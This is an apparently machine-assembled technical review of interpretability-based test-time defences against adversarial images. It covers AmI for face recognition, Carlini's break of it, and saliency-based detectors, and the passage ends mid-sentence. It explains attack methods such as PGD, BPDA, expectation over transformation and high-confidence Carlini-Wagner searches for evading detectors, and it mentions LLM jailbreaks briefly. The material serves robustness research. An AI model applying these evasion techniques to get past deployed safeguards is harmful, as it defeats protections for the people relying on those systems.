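# Defending neural networks at inference time with interpretability signals: methods and evidence

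## Adversarial inputs and the two places to defend against them

A neural network that classifies images takes in a grid of numbers, passes it through a stack of layers and outputs a score, called a logit, for each class. The network predicts the class with the highest logit. Each layer consists of units called neurons, and a neuron's value for a given input is its activation. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how each layer's activations depend on the previous layer's. After training comes inference, or test time, when the network processes new inputs and its weights normally stay fixed.

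Image classifiers that are accurate on ordinary pictures often fail on pictures made to fool them. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed how GoogLeNet, an image classifier, classified a photograph by shifting its pixel values by about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store. An adversarial example is an input altered, usually within a small fixed limit, so that a model gets it wrong. The alteration is called a perturbation. This weakness matters wherever someone benefits from a wrong answer. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) mentions road signs in front of self-driving cars, malware and spam filters, and ad blockers.

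Engineers can defend a network during training or at test time. They can change how they train it so that the finished weights resist attack, and the main method for this is adversarial training. Or they can intervene while a trained network, called the base model, processes an input, which is called a test-time defence. Some test-time defences draw on interpretability research, which studies what the parts of a network do. Researchers have tried these defences in face recognition, general image classifiers and, more recently, language models.

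### What the attacker may do

Calling a model robust means little without a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defence, because without one there may be no experiment that could contradict the defender's claim.

The goal is usually any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, which is harder, the attacker picks the wrong answer in advance.

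For the capabilities, write $x$ for the image, $y$ for its correct class, $f(x)_k$ for the network's score for class $k$, and $\delta$ for the perturbation. With pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, an attack succeeds if it finds a $\delta$ such that

$$\arg\max_k f(x+\delta)_k \neq y, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \qquad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d .$$

The $\ell_\infty$ norm (read "l-infinity") of $\delta$ is the largest change to any single value, so the middle condition limits how much each value can change but not how many values can change. The last condition keeps the result a valid image.

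Ordinary image files store the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255. A budget of $\epsilon = 8/255$ lets each value go up or down by at most 8, about 3% of the full range. This is the usual budget for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. The usual budget for ImageNet's larger photographs is 4/255. Some experiments use the $\ell_2$ norm instead, which limits the overall length of the perturbation.

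Random noise of three per cent is mostly harmless. Goodfellow and colleagues explained why a chosen perturbation of the same size does so much more. A neuron adds up its $n$ inputs, each multiplied by a weight. If an attacker raises every input with a positive weight by $\epsilon$ and lowers every input with a negative weight by $\epsilon$, the sum rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average absolute weight. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so at $\epsilon = 8/255$ the sum rises by about $96m$. Random changes largely cancel out. Training on random noise hardly helps against adversarial inputs. Two networks trained on handwritten digits with added noise still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of adversarial digits, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

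The budget is a convention based on the assumption that so small a change cannot alter what the picture shows. Real attackers need not respect it, but it is useful as a minimum test, because a model that fails within the budget will almost certainly fail against a less constrained attacker. Language models have no equivalent budget. The typical attack on them is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that harmful output is unwelcome whatever the prompt, so the attack does not have to stay close to an original input.

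A white-box attacker has the full model, including its weights, and knows how the defence works. If the defence uses fresh random numbers, this attacker knows their distribution but not the values drawn. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs, sometimes with a limit on the number of queries. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming a white-box attacker, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when its design is public.

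### Changing the weights or changing the computation

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that keep the loss $L$ low on average. The loss is a number that grows as the model gives the correct class less probability. Adversarial training puts an attacker inside that objective. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, it reads

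$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big] .$$

The inner part of the formula finds the permitted perturbation that raises the loss most for each training image. The outer part chooses the weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the data $\mathcal{D}$. If the loss is small even for the worst perturbation, no attack within the budget can succeed.

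Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a large network, so in practice an attack stands in for it. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives, for every pixel value, the direction in which to push it and how strongly the loss responds. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), due to Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step of size $\epsilon$ in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and after each one moves the image back inside the budget, an operation written $\Pi$:

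$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big) .$$

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD for seven steps of two pixel levels each, from a random starting point. The repeated steps matter because networks trained on single-step FGSM examples with a large perturbation budget adapted to that narrow set and showed no robustness against PGD.

A test-time defence leaves this procedure aside. If the network is split at some layer, then $f(x) = h(A(x))$, where $A(x)$ is the activations at that layer and $h$ is everything after it. The defender can correct the input before it enters the network or alter the activations, for instance by computing $h(m(x)\cdot A(x))$ with a mask $m(x)$ that shrinks some neurons and keeps others. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) calls the first approach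 input purification and the second model adaptation, a term that also covers methods that adjust parameters for each input.

The two approaches differ partly in when they require extra computation. Adversarial training makes training much more computationally intensive and usually reduces accuracy on clean images, but it produces an ordinary network that runs at ordinary speed. A test-time defence needs little or no training but adds computation for every input. It can be added to a network trained by someone else, and its response can vary from one input to the next. That flexibility also makes it hard to test, and the nine adaptive test-time defences in the 2022 study all proved weaker than originally reported.

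Defenses at training time and at inference time can be combined. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (Kulkarni and Weng, 2024) applies IG-Defense, a method based on neuron-level interpretability, to base models that have already been adversarially trained, to try to add a few more points of robustness.

### Signals from inside the network

An interpretability signal measures what some part of the input or the network contributes to the output. Defences have used four kinds.

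Attribution, or saliency, scores each part of the input by how much the model's output depends on it. The simplest version again uses a gradient. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes the partial derivative for a pixel as the rate at which the output changes when only that pixel changes. Plotting the scores over the image produces a heat map.

Neuron importance applies the same idea to the network's own units. One can switch off a neuron, run a batch of cat pictures, and record how far the score for "cat" falls on average. Repeating this for each neuron in a layer and each class gives every class a neuron importance ranking, which orders the neurons by how much they matter to that class.

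The activations of a layer are a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. Some properties of an input correspond roughly to movement along one direction in this space, and a direction involves many neurons at once. Researchers often estimate such a direction by subtracting the average activations for one set of inputs (such as harmless requests) from the average for another (such as harmful ones). Adding the direction to the activations during inference changes the model's behaviour, and a direction used this way is called a steering vector.

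Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) addresses this problem by using a second network to represent the activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. These features tend to be easier to name than neurons, and a defender can strengthen or weaken individual ones.

Interpretability signals might help against attacks because a perturbation that changes a model's answer must also change something between the image and the answer, even if the perturbation is invisible. Kulkarni and Weng looked for that change in five CIFAR-10 models under PGD. When an attack succeeded, activations fell in the neurons important to the true class and rose in those important to the wrongly predicted class, while other neurons changed only slightly. A defender might suppress that shift, or at least detect it. *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial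 Examples with Model Explanations* (2021) takes the detection approach.

This reasoning is incomplete because the standard PGD objective doesn't reward hiding the attack's traces. An attacker who knows which signal the defence uses can add a term to the objective that rewards keeping that signal normal. Only experiments with such attacks can settle whether the trace survives.

### Standard attacks and the ways defences mislead them

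A careless user can get PGD's settings wrong, especially the step size and the choice of loss. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces Auto-PGD (APGD), which sets the step size automatically. APGD begins with large steps and checks its progress at fixed points. Whenever progress stalls, it halves the step size and returns to the best image so far. The paper combines two versions of APGD, each with a different loss, with two other attacks in a package called AutoAttack. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer, and Square Attack is a black-box random search that needs only the model's scores. An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks, so the result is a worst-case robust accuracy. On 49 published deterministic models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust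 accuracy than the original paper in every case but one, and in 13 cases the drop was more than ten percentage points.

RobustBench is the public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that it lists 186 adversarially trained models, 98 of them for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where the best has 75.28% robust accuracy. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020) excludes models that have zero gradients, use random components or run an optimisation loop during inference, because these features tend to make standard attacks fail without making the model much more robust. Many test-time defences have at least one of these features.

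This failure is called gradient masking. The model still has adversarial examples, but following the defence's gradients no longer leads an attack to them, so the model looks more robust than it is. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They got past six of the seven completely and one partly, with tools that are now routine.

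Backward-pass approximation (BPDA) is an attack on defences that contain a non-differentiable step. Suppose the defence rounds pixel values to a few levels. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so no useful gradient passes through it. The attacker uses the real rounding in the forward pass, but computes gradients in the backward pass as if the rounding were a smooth function that behaves similarly. Often a function that returns its input unchanged is good enough.

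Attacking a randomised defence calls for expectation over transformation (EoT). A single gradient from a model that changes with every run is mostly noise, so the attacker averages gradients over many runs. Croce and Hein used 20 runs for each step.

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on another model and applies it to the target, without using the defended model's gradients. Transfer attacks are usually weaker than direct ones. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 45.8% accuracy under direct PGD, 64.2% under PGD examples from a separately trained copy, and 86.0% under examples from a copy with only ordinary training. Against a test-time defence, a transfer attack can be stronger than a direct one, because the attacker can compute the perturbation on the underlying base model, whose gradients are intact.

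An adaptive attack uses whichever of these suit the defence it targets. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without an adaptive attack to be of very limited use, because existing attacks and their default settings were tuned on older defences. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) develops attacks for each of thirteen published defences. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) counts more than 50 defences from leading venues that adaptive attacks have bypassed.

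Some symptoms of masking are visible in attack results. Athalye and colleagues advise suspicion when a one-step attack beats a many-step one, when a black-box attack beats a white-box one, or when an attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some images. One defence on RobustBench showed the second symptom. Its paper reported 52.4% robust accuracy, but the figure was 18.50% under AutoAttack, with much of the drop due to the black-box Square Attack. When the RobustBench team ran Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one, the figure fell to 7.40%. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, finds no single procedure that deals with masking across deterministic, random, multimodal and agentic systems.

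### Why a failed attack proves little

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation. There are too many perturbations to check them all. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image has up to 17 possible settings, and computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer. Researchers therefore estimate it by running attacks and counting the inputs that the model still classifies correctly.

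Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly, and 50 of those 90 have an adversarial example somewhere within the budget. The true robust accuracy is 40%. An attack that finds 20 of the 50 leaves 70 images standing, and the paper reports 70%. A better attack finds 45 and the figure drops to 45%. No attack can push it below 40%, because every success has to produce an actual perturbation that works. In general,

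$$\text{measured robust accuracy} = \text{true robust accuracy} + \text{share of vulnerable inputs that the attack missed} .$$

The last term is never negative and nobody knows its size. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound, and only a stronger attack can show how loose it was. (Certified methods approach from the other side and prove a lower bound, which is often far too pessimistic.)

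Accuracy under attack may overstate a network's robustness only modestly if the defence is sound and the attack is reasonable. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network scores 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. With other defences, all of the measured robustness can disappear under a different attack. Croce and Hein tested a network by Pang and colleagues that was 93.52% accurate on clean images. Its accuracy was 89.48% under APGD with the usual cross-entropy loss, but 0.00% under APGD with their alternative loss, using the same weights and budget.

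Cross-entropy loss can fail under PGD simply because a model's logits are large. If a two-class model gives "cat" a logit of 5 and "dog" a logit of 2, the probability of "cat" is about 95%. The cross-entropy gradient contains the remaining 5% as a factor, so it is small but usable. Multiplying all the model's logits by 100 changes none of its decisions, but it shrinks the remaining probability to around $10^{-130}$, which the usual number format rounds to zero. The gradient is then zero as well, and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues, whose gradients were zero at almost every pixel value. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make PGD work again. Croce and Hein's alternative loss is a ratio of differences between logits, so rescaling the logits doesn't affect it.

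Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) test the attack itself in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. They keep a defended network's internal features but replace its last layer with a new two-way classifier, trained to separate points well inside the perturbation budget from points at its edge. This guarantees that each image they test has an adversarial example. If an attack cannot find these examples, its failure on the original model is not good evidence that the model is robust. The original evaluations of eleven out of thirteen published defences failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two.

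## 2018: strengthening interpretable neurons in face recognition, and the refutation

*Attacks Meet Interpretability* (Tao, Ma and colleagues, 2018) describes AmI, a detector based on the expectation that a face-recognition network should tell people apart by their eyes, noses and mouths. AmI runs each photograph through the original network and a second version that amplifies neurons tied to facial features and damps others. If the two versions identify different people, AmI rejects the photograph as adversarial.

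The paper's opening example is a photograph of the actress Isla Fisher. After a perturbation too faint to see, VGG-Face, a widely used face-recognition network, identified her as the actor A.J. Buckley. Her eyes, nose and mouth looked the same, so Tao and colleagues reasoned that the new answer must come from neurons that people can't interpret. Damping those neurons should change the answer for the altered photograph but not for an ordinary one.

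### Which neurons respond to a nose

AmI first finds the neurons to amplify, which Tao and colleagues call attribute witnesses. The activation of a witness for the nose should change when the nose changes and otherwise stay the same. A program outlines the facial features, people label the outlines, and AmI then checks each condition with edited photographs.

Attribute substitution checks the first condition. It takes a base photograph $x$, pastes in other people's noses and leaves the rest of the face alone. If $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$, the change is

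$$\Delta_j^{\mathrm{sub}} = |a_j(x) - a_j(x_{\mathrm{sub}})| .$$

A neuron becomes a candidate if its change is larger than the median change in its layer.

Attribute preservation works the other way round. It pastes the base photograph's nose onto other people's faces and keeps the neurons whose activations differ from the base by no more than the median. The witnesses are the neurons that pass both tests:

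$$W = \{\, j : \Delta_j^{\mathrm{sub}} > \mathrm{median} \,\} \cap \{\, j : \Delta_j^{\mathrm{pres}} \le \mathrm{median} \,\} .$$

Either test alone selects too many neurons. A neuron that responds to overall skin brightness will react to a new nose, but also to a new forehead. A neuron that hardly responds to anything will pass the preservation test even if it has no connection to noses. For a single photograph, each test passes about half of a layer by design. Based on ten photographs, fewer than 20 neurons per facial feature pass both tests in any layer, with layers ranging from 64 to 4,096 neurons.

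Covering the nose with a black or white rectangle, instead of swapping it, did not work well. Covering picks out neurons that respond to whether a nose is present, whereas a face-recognition network has to distinguish between different people's noses.

Tao and colleagues checked the witnesses by training small classifiers to detect whether a facial feature was present from the witness activations alone. On one set of photographs, these classifiers were right 98.5% of the time for noses and 99.0% for mouths. Classifiers trained on the layer that other researchers regard as VGG-Face's description of a face were right 95.5% of the time for noses and 85.5% for mouths. The witnesses therefore carry information about facial features in ordinary photographs, but this experiment doesn't test whether an attacker has to leave the witnesses unchanged.

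### Amplifying and damping

AmI modifies activations layer by layer. It damps a non-witness neuron only if its activation $v$ is above the mean for the witnesses in the same layer:

$$v' = e^{-\frac{v-\mu}{\alpha\sigma}} \, v .$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the witness activations, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the damping. With $\alpha$ set to 100, the damping is gentle. A neuron one standard deviation above the mean loses 1% of its value, and a neuron ten standard deviations above loses about 10%.

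The formula for witnesses has two parts:

$$v' = s\,v + \Big(1 - e^{-\frac{v-\min}{\beta\sigma}}\Big) v .$$

With $s = 1.15$, the first part raises every witness's value by 15%. The second part adds a bonus that is larger for witnesses further above the minimum, $\min$, and can never exceed the neuron's own value. The parameter $\beta$ controls how fast the bonus grows. At the paper's setting of $\beta = 60$, a witness three standard deviations above the minimum ends up 20% higher than it started, compared with 60% higher at $\beta = 5$. Tao and colleagues report choosing both settings using 100 genuine photographs, but they don't explain what $\beta$ is for.

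AmI also alters the pooling layers, which summarise neighbouring activations. It trims the border from the activation maps of non-witness neurons and stretches the rest back to full size, so a 28 by 28 map shrinks to 24 by 24 and then expands again. Kulkarni and Weng's IG-Defense also favours selected neurons, but it ranks neurons by class and masks the ones it doesn't select.

### The published results

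The test used seven attacks, with 100 adversarial photographs for each. Two add a visible patch, in one case shaped like glasses. Three are versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for a small perturbation that produces a chosen wrong answer. The other two are FGSM and a many-step variant. AmI detected 94% of the adversarial photographs on average and wrongly flagged 9.91% of genuine ones. It flagged 8.97% of 1,000 photographs from a separate collection of celebrity faces.

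Tao and colleagues compared their method with feature squeezing, which they considered the state of the art. Feature squeezing also relies on disagreement, but it alters the image instead of the network. It reduces the number of colours or smooths the image, then checks whether the network's output changes much. On VGG-Face, it detected 55% of the attacks and flagged 23.3% of genuine photographs.

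The paper also tested AmI with parts removed. The detection rates below are averages over its twelve test conditions.

| Detector | Attacks detected | Genuine photographs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 55% | 23.3% |
| AmI | 94% | 9.9% |
| AmI, damping only | 89% | 7.9% |
| AmI, amplifying only | 58% | 2.3% |
| AmI, witnesses from substitution only | 95% | 20.4% |
| AmI, witnesses from preservation only | 90% | 30.6% |
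| AmI, without the nose witnesses | 93% | 27.4% |

Better witnesses barely affect how many attacks AmI catches, but they do affect how many genuine photographs it rejects. Dropping the preservation test or leaving out the nose changes the detection rate by about a point. Most of the detection seems to come from simply disturbing the network, and the interpretability signal mainly helps to choose a disturbance that makes AmI reject fewer genuine photographs. The damping row also includes the trimming and stretching of the pooling layers, which the paper does not test separately, so it is hard to say how much the damping formula contributes.

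In *Attacks Meet Interpretability* (2018), amplifying the witnesses was the step most closely tied to the paper's idea, but on its own it had detection rates of only 8% to 19% against visible patches. One of the three NeurIPS reviewers asked why, and none asked for an attack designed with knowledge of the defence. The conference selected the paper as a spotlight, as it did for about 3% of submissions.

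Carlini and Wagner (2017) had examined ten detectors and defeated all of them in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, which the AmI paper cites. Six were much less effective than their inventors believed, even against an attacker who did not know a detector was there.

Feature squeezing had also proved vulnerable to attack. In *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), He, Wei and colleagues took a set of images and, for every one, found an altered version that the network misclassified in the same way with and without squeezing. On CIFAR-10, the altered pictures had a lower average disagreement score than the originals (0.168 against 0.225), so the detector rated them as less suspicious. Xu, Evans and Qi replied in *Feature Squeezing* (2017) that this attacker could change any pixel by any amount. When they capped each change at 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the attack succeeded at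 most 1% of the time.

The objection was reasonable, but a simpler attack also succeeded. In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) used the standard Carlini-Wagner attack with a higher confidence setting, which makes the model's mistakes more confident. The attack's success rate on 100 CIFAR-10 images rose from 32% at a setting of 10 to 100% at a setting of 70. The perturbations also grew, and at the highest setting the largest pixel change averaged 0.24, almost eight times the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

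### Carlini's test

Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, answers the question of its title with a one-word abstract: "No."

Carlini first had to work out what AmI claimed, because the paper gave no threat model or perturbation limit. Its authors told him privately that they had meant a limit of 0.01, about a third of the usual 8/255.

Carlini then ignored the defence and attacked the original network alone, asking for confident mistakes. In the Carlini-Wagner attack, confidence is an explicit setting, written $\kappa$. For a chosen wrong class $t$, the attack minimises

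$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} f(x')_i - f(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big) .$$

The first term keeps the perturbation small, and the constant $c$ balances the two terms. The second term keeps falling until class $t$ leads every other class by $\kappa$. At $\kappa = 0$ the attack stops as soon as the picture crosses into the wrong class, and a larger $\kappa$ pushes the picture further into that class.

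For each photograph, Carlini picked a wrong identity at random, computed a high-confidence adversarial example for that identity on the original network, and checked whether the altered network gave the same wrong answer. If it didn't, he tried another identity. The attack took a median of 25 attempts per photograph and eventually succeeded on all of them. AmI therefore detected 0% of the final adversarial examples, while it flagged 9.9% of genuine photographs.

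The attack is cruder than those figures may suggest, because it relies on repeated attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a median of 25 would mean that AmI stopped about 97% of them, which fits the high detection rates in the original paper. A white-box attacker can keep retrying because they can check each candidate in private. Retrying would be harder for someone holding a printed photograph up to a camera if the system locked after a few failures.

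The result also covers only untargeted attacks, since Carlini accepted any wrong identity that worked. However, he did not try to optimise against the altered network, partly because the defence used Caffe, a software framework he preferred to avoid. He expected an attack aimed at both networks to be far more efficient.

### Why two similar networks make the same mistakes

A second network is a useful check on the first if the two make independent errors. There is little reason to expect this of AmI, because its second network has the same weights as the first, receives the same photograph and differs only in how it scales some activations.

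Suppose the adjustments shift each logit by at most $\Delta$. They can then lower the leader by $\Delta$ and raise a rival by $\Delta$, so a wrong identity that leads all others by more than $2\Delta$ in the original network still leads in the altered one. The two networks can disagree only when the lead is $2\Delta$ or less. To this extent, AmI measures how close a photograph is to a decision boundary, regardless of why the network gave its answer. An attack that stops just past the boundary is easy to detect, but an attacker who sets a large $\kappa$ seeks a lead that survives the adjustments. Genuine photographs near a boundary become false positives.

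The size of the perturbation limits how large a lead the attacker can build, which may be why Carlini needed so many attempts at 0.01.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, analyse when an attack on one model works on another. For a small perturbation of length $r$ along the first model's gradient, the loss of the second model rises by approximately

$$r \, \|\nabla_x L_2\| \cos\theta ,$$

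where $\nabla_x L_2$ is the second model's gradient and $\theta$ is the angle between the two models' gradients. Transfer is easiest when the second model is sensitive to its input and the gradients point the same way. Demontis and colleagues confirmed this pattern on handwritten digits, faces and Android malware. A network and its lightly adjusted copy should have similar gradients, though nobody seems to have measured the angle for AmI.

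VGG-Face distinguishes more than 2,500 people, so if the altered network's mistakes were unrelated to the original's, the two would give the same wrong answer about once in 2,500 attempts. A rough estimate from the median in Carlini's figures is about once in 37.

The same adversarial examples can fool detectors with different designs. He et al. built adversarial examples against each of three independently developed detectors, then tested them on the other two. Between 18% and 96% also fooled the second detector, depending on the pair. Combining all three detectors raised the average perturbation needed for an attack from 0.11 to 0.18, which was still invisible. They also attacked an ensemble of separately trained classifiers by minimising the sum of its members' losses, and succeeded on every image. The same approach would apply directly to AmI's two networks.

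A more general result also gives reason to doubt strong claims about detection. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that a detector robust to perturbations of size $\epsilon$ can be turned into a classifier robust to perturbations of size $\epsilon/2$. When the detector rejects a picture, the classifier searches within $\epsilon/2$ of it for a picture the detector accepts, and outputs that picture's label. The search always succeeds because the clean original is within that distance. Any accepted picture it finds is within $\epsilon$ of the original, so a robust detector must label it correctly.

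The search is far too slow for practical use, but the proof can be used to check whether a claim is plausible. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied the existence of classifiers far more robust than any known. By the same reasoning, if a version of AmI worked within 0.01, adjusting some activations in an ordinary network would be enough to produce a face classifier robust within 0.005.

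### The reproductions and the parameter beta

Two later papers tried to show that part of AmI still works. Qian Ma posted *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* in October 2023 and withdrew it nine days later. Its abstract reported that AmI depended heavily on its settings and could still detect Carlini's attack with different ones. Ma and Ye make the same argument with full results in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025).

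Ma and Ye used the original code and data but could not reproduce the published detection rates at $\beta = 60$. They could match the published rates exactly by choosing a new $\beta$ for nearly every attack.

| Attack | Published detection | Reproduced at β = 60 | β that restores the published rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, first target | 97% | 19% | 8 |
| Patch, second target | 98% | 40% | 8 |
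| Glasses, first target | 85% | 36% | 19 |
| Glasses, second target | 85% | 44% | 16.5 |
| FGSM | 91% | 66% | 12 |
| Many-step FGSM | 90% | 61% | 14 |

A defender cannot use this table to choose $\beta$, because the right value depends on the attack, which the defender does not know in advance. Ma and Ye also give no false-positive rates for these tuned settings, so the table does not show how often each one would flag clean inputs as attacks.

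AmI's results also varied with the software setup. VGG-Face misclassified one photograph of person 1997 as person 32 on all three setups tested. The altered network gave the same result on Linux with Caffe, so AmI missed the attack. On Windows and on a Mac, both using PyTorch, the altered network classified the photograph as two other people, and AmI detected the attack. These comparisons involve only a few photographs and change the operating system and the framework together, so they cannot isolate the cause.

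Ma and Ye revisited Carlini's result by generating 6,705 images with his published code. At $\beta = 60$, three of the images they tested fooled both networks in the same way. At $\beta = 5$, none did. They concluded that AmI could detect the attack after all, but their full counts suggest a different interpretation.

| Original network | Altered network | β = 60 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 4,241 | 437 |
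| Correct | Wrong | 10 | 4,948 |
| Wrong | Correct | 4 | 0 |
| Wrong | Same wrong answer | 3 | 0 |
| Wrong | Different wrong answer | 6 | 1,320 |
| Total | | 4,264 | 6,705 |

The second row counts images that the original network identified correctly and AmI flagged anyway. As a share of all correctly identified images, that gives

$$\beta = 60: \;\; \frac{10}{4{,}241+10} = \frac{10}{4{,}251} \approx 0.2\%, \qquad \beta = 5: \;\; \frac{4{,}948}{437+4{,}948} = \frac{4{,}948}{5{,}385} \approx 92\% .$$

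Ma and Ye do not report these two rates, which were calculated from the counts in their table. At $\beta = 5$ the altered network identified only 437 of 6,705 images correctly, or 6.5%, and it disagreed with the original network on almost every image, including the attack images. When the original network was wrong, the altered one never identified the right person.

These rates differ from ordinary false-positive rates because the images came from Carlini's attack code. The correctly identified images are those on which the attack failed, so they may carry perturbations that clean photographs lack. The two columns also cover different numbers of images. If the smaller set is part of the larger, as Ma and Ye's description suggests, the difference in size cannot explain the result. Even if all 437 images that were not flagged belonged to the smaller set, AmI at $\beta = 5$ would have flagged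 3,814 of the 4,251 correctly identified images in that set, or 90%.

Ma and Ye criticise the original paper for testing only adversarial examples and overlooking false positives, but Tao and colleagues did report false positives on two collections of photographs. The criticism applies better to the claim for $\beta = 5$. Tramèr's definition of a robust detector rules out this kind of success because it requires the detector to classify the clean input correctly. Without that requirement, a detector that rejects everything would count as perfect.

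Ma and Ye's experiment also leaves open whether an attacker who knew that $\beta$ had been changed to 5 would fail. Carlini's method keeps trying until it finds an image on which both networks agree, and the three images that got past AmI did so at $\beta = 60$. Changing $\beta$ afterwards replaces the network they had to fool, and Ma and Ye did not repeat the search or optimise an attack against the new one.

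## 2018 to 2026: using saliency to find and mask the attacked part of an input

AmI, the 2018 face-recognition detector, amplified the same neurons for every photograph. Other defences compute a new attribution map for each input and hide the parts that score highest. The defender can then treat a changed prediction as a sign of attack, or use the new prediction in the hope that it is correct. Both approaches need the attacked parts to score highly, but the attacker can influence the scores because they are computed from an input the attacker controls.

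### Detecting attacks from the map

Jha, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*, reasoned that an attack too faint to see must rely on a small number of pixels with very high attributions. They scored pixels with integrated gradients, a method that compares the image $x$ with a baseline image $u$, such as an all-black one. The method moves gradually from the baseline to the image and averages the gradient along the way:

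$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - u_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(u+\alpha(x-u)\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

Here $F$ is the network's score for its predicted class. The pixel attributions add up to $F(x)-F(u)$, a property called completeness.

The detector blackens the pixels with the highest positive attributions, starting with a few and adding more, and flags the image if the predicted class changes. Blackening 0.4% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs had the following effect.

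| Images | Share whose predicted class changed |
|---|---|
| Clean | 33% |
| FGSM, three strengths | 71% to 76% |
| PGD | 71% |
| DeepFool | 95% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 97% |
| Toaster patch | 98.14% |
| Baseball patch | 99.20% |
| Banana patch | 99.71% |

The last three rows are adversarial patches, confined regions where the attacker can set the pixels to any value. They were easy to detect because most of the high-attribution pixels fell inside them. However, the detector would also wrongly reject a third of ordinary photographs (first row). Blackening only 0.1% of the pixels lowers that to 18%, which is still high.

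DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner attacks usually stop just past a decision boundary, so their high detection rates may, as with AmI, be due more to closeness to the boundary than to anything specific to the saliency map. The evidence for this is mixed, because Carlini-Wagner examples were the hardest to detect, at 53%, on handwritten digits with the top 20% of attributions masked.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, looked at the overall spread of the attributions. Their leave-one-out method blanks one pixel at a time and records how far the probability of the predicted class $c$ falls:

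$$\phi(x)_i = f(x)_c - f(x_{(i)})_c ,$$

where $x_{(i)}$ is the image with pixel $i$ set to zero. They measured the spread with the interquartile range, which is the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores. Adversarial images had a wider spread than clean ones, perhaps because attacks push images into regions where the network's output is unstable.

This signal failed against high-confidence adversarial examples, the kind Carlini used against AmI. Yang and colleagues therefore also computed attributions for neurons in the middle layers, where they expected some of the uncertainty to remain. They then trained a logistic regression on the spreads of all these attributions to separate adversarial from clean images. This training requires examples of attacks, and the experiments used 1,000 adversarial images per attack.

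Papers on detection often report the AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. ML-LOO had an AUC of 0.995 against the Carlini-Wagner attack on one CIFAR-10 network, but a detector with a high AUC can still perform poorly at the thresholds people would use in practice. On a network trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, ML-LOO's AUC against the same attack was 0.958. It detected 7% of the attacks when the threshold was set to flag 1% of clean images, and 88% when it was set to flag 10%.

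Yang and colleagues criticised an earlier detector that fed saliency maps to a second neural network, because an attacker could perturb an image to fool both networks at once. The same objection applies to a logistic regression trained on attributions.

PASA drops the trained detector. In this method, Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024), in *PASA*, add random noise $\eta$ to the input and measure how much the logits $Z$ and the integrated-gradients map change:

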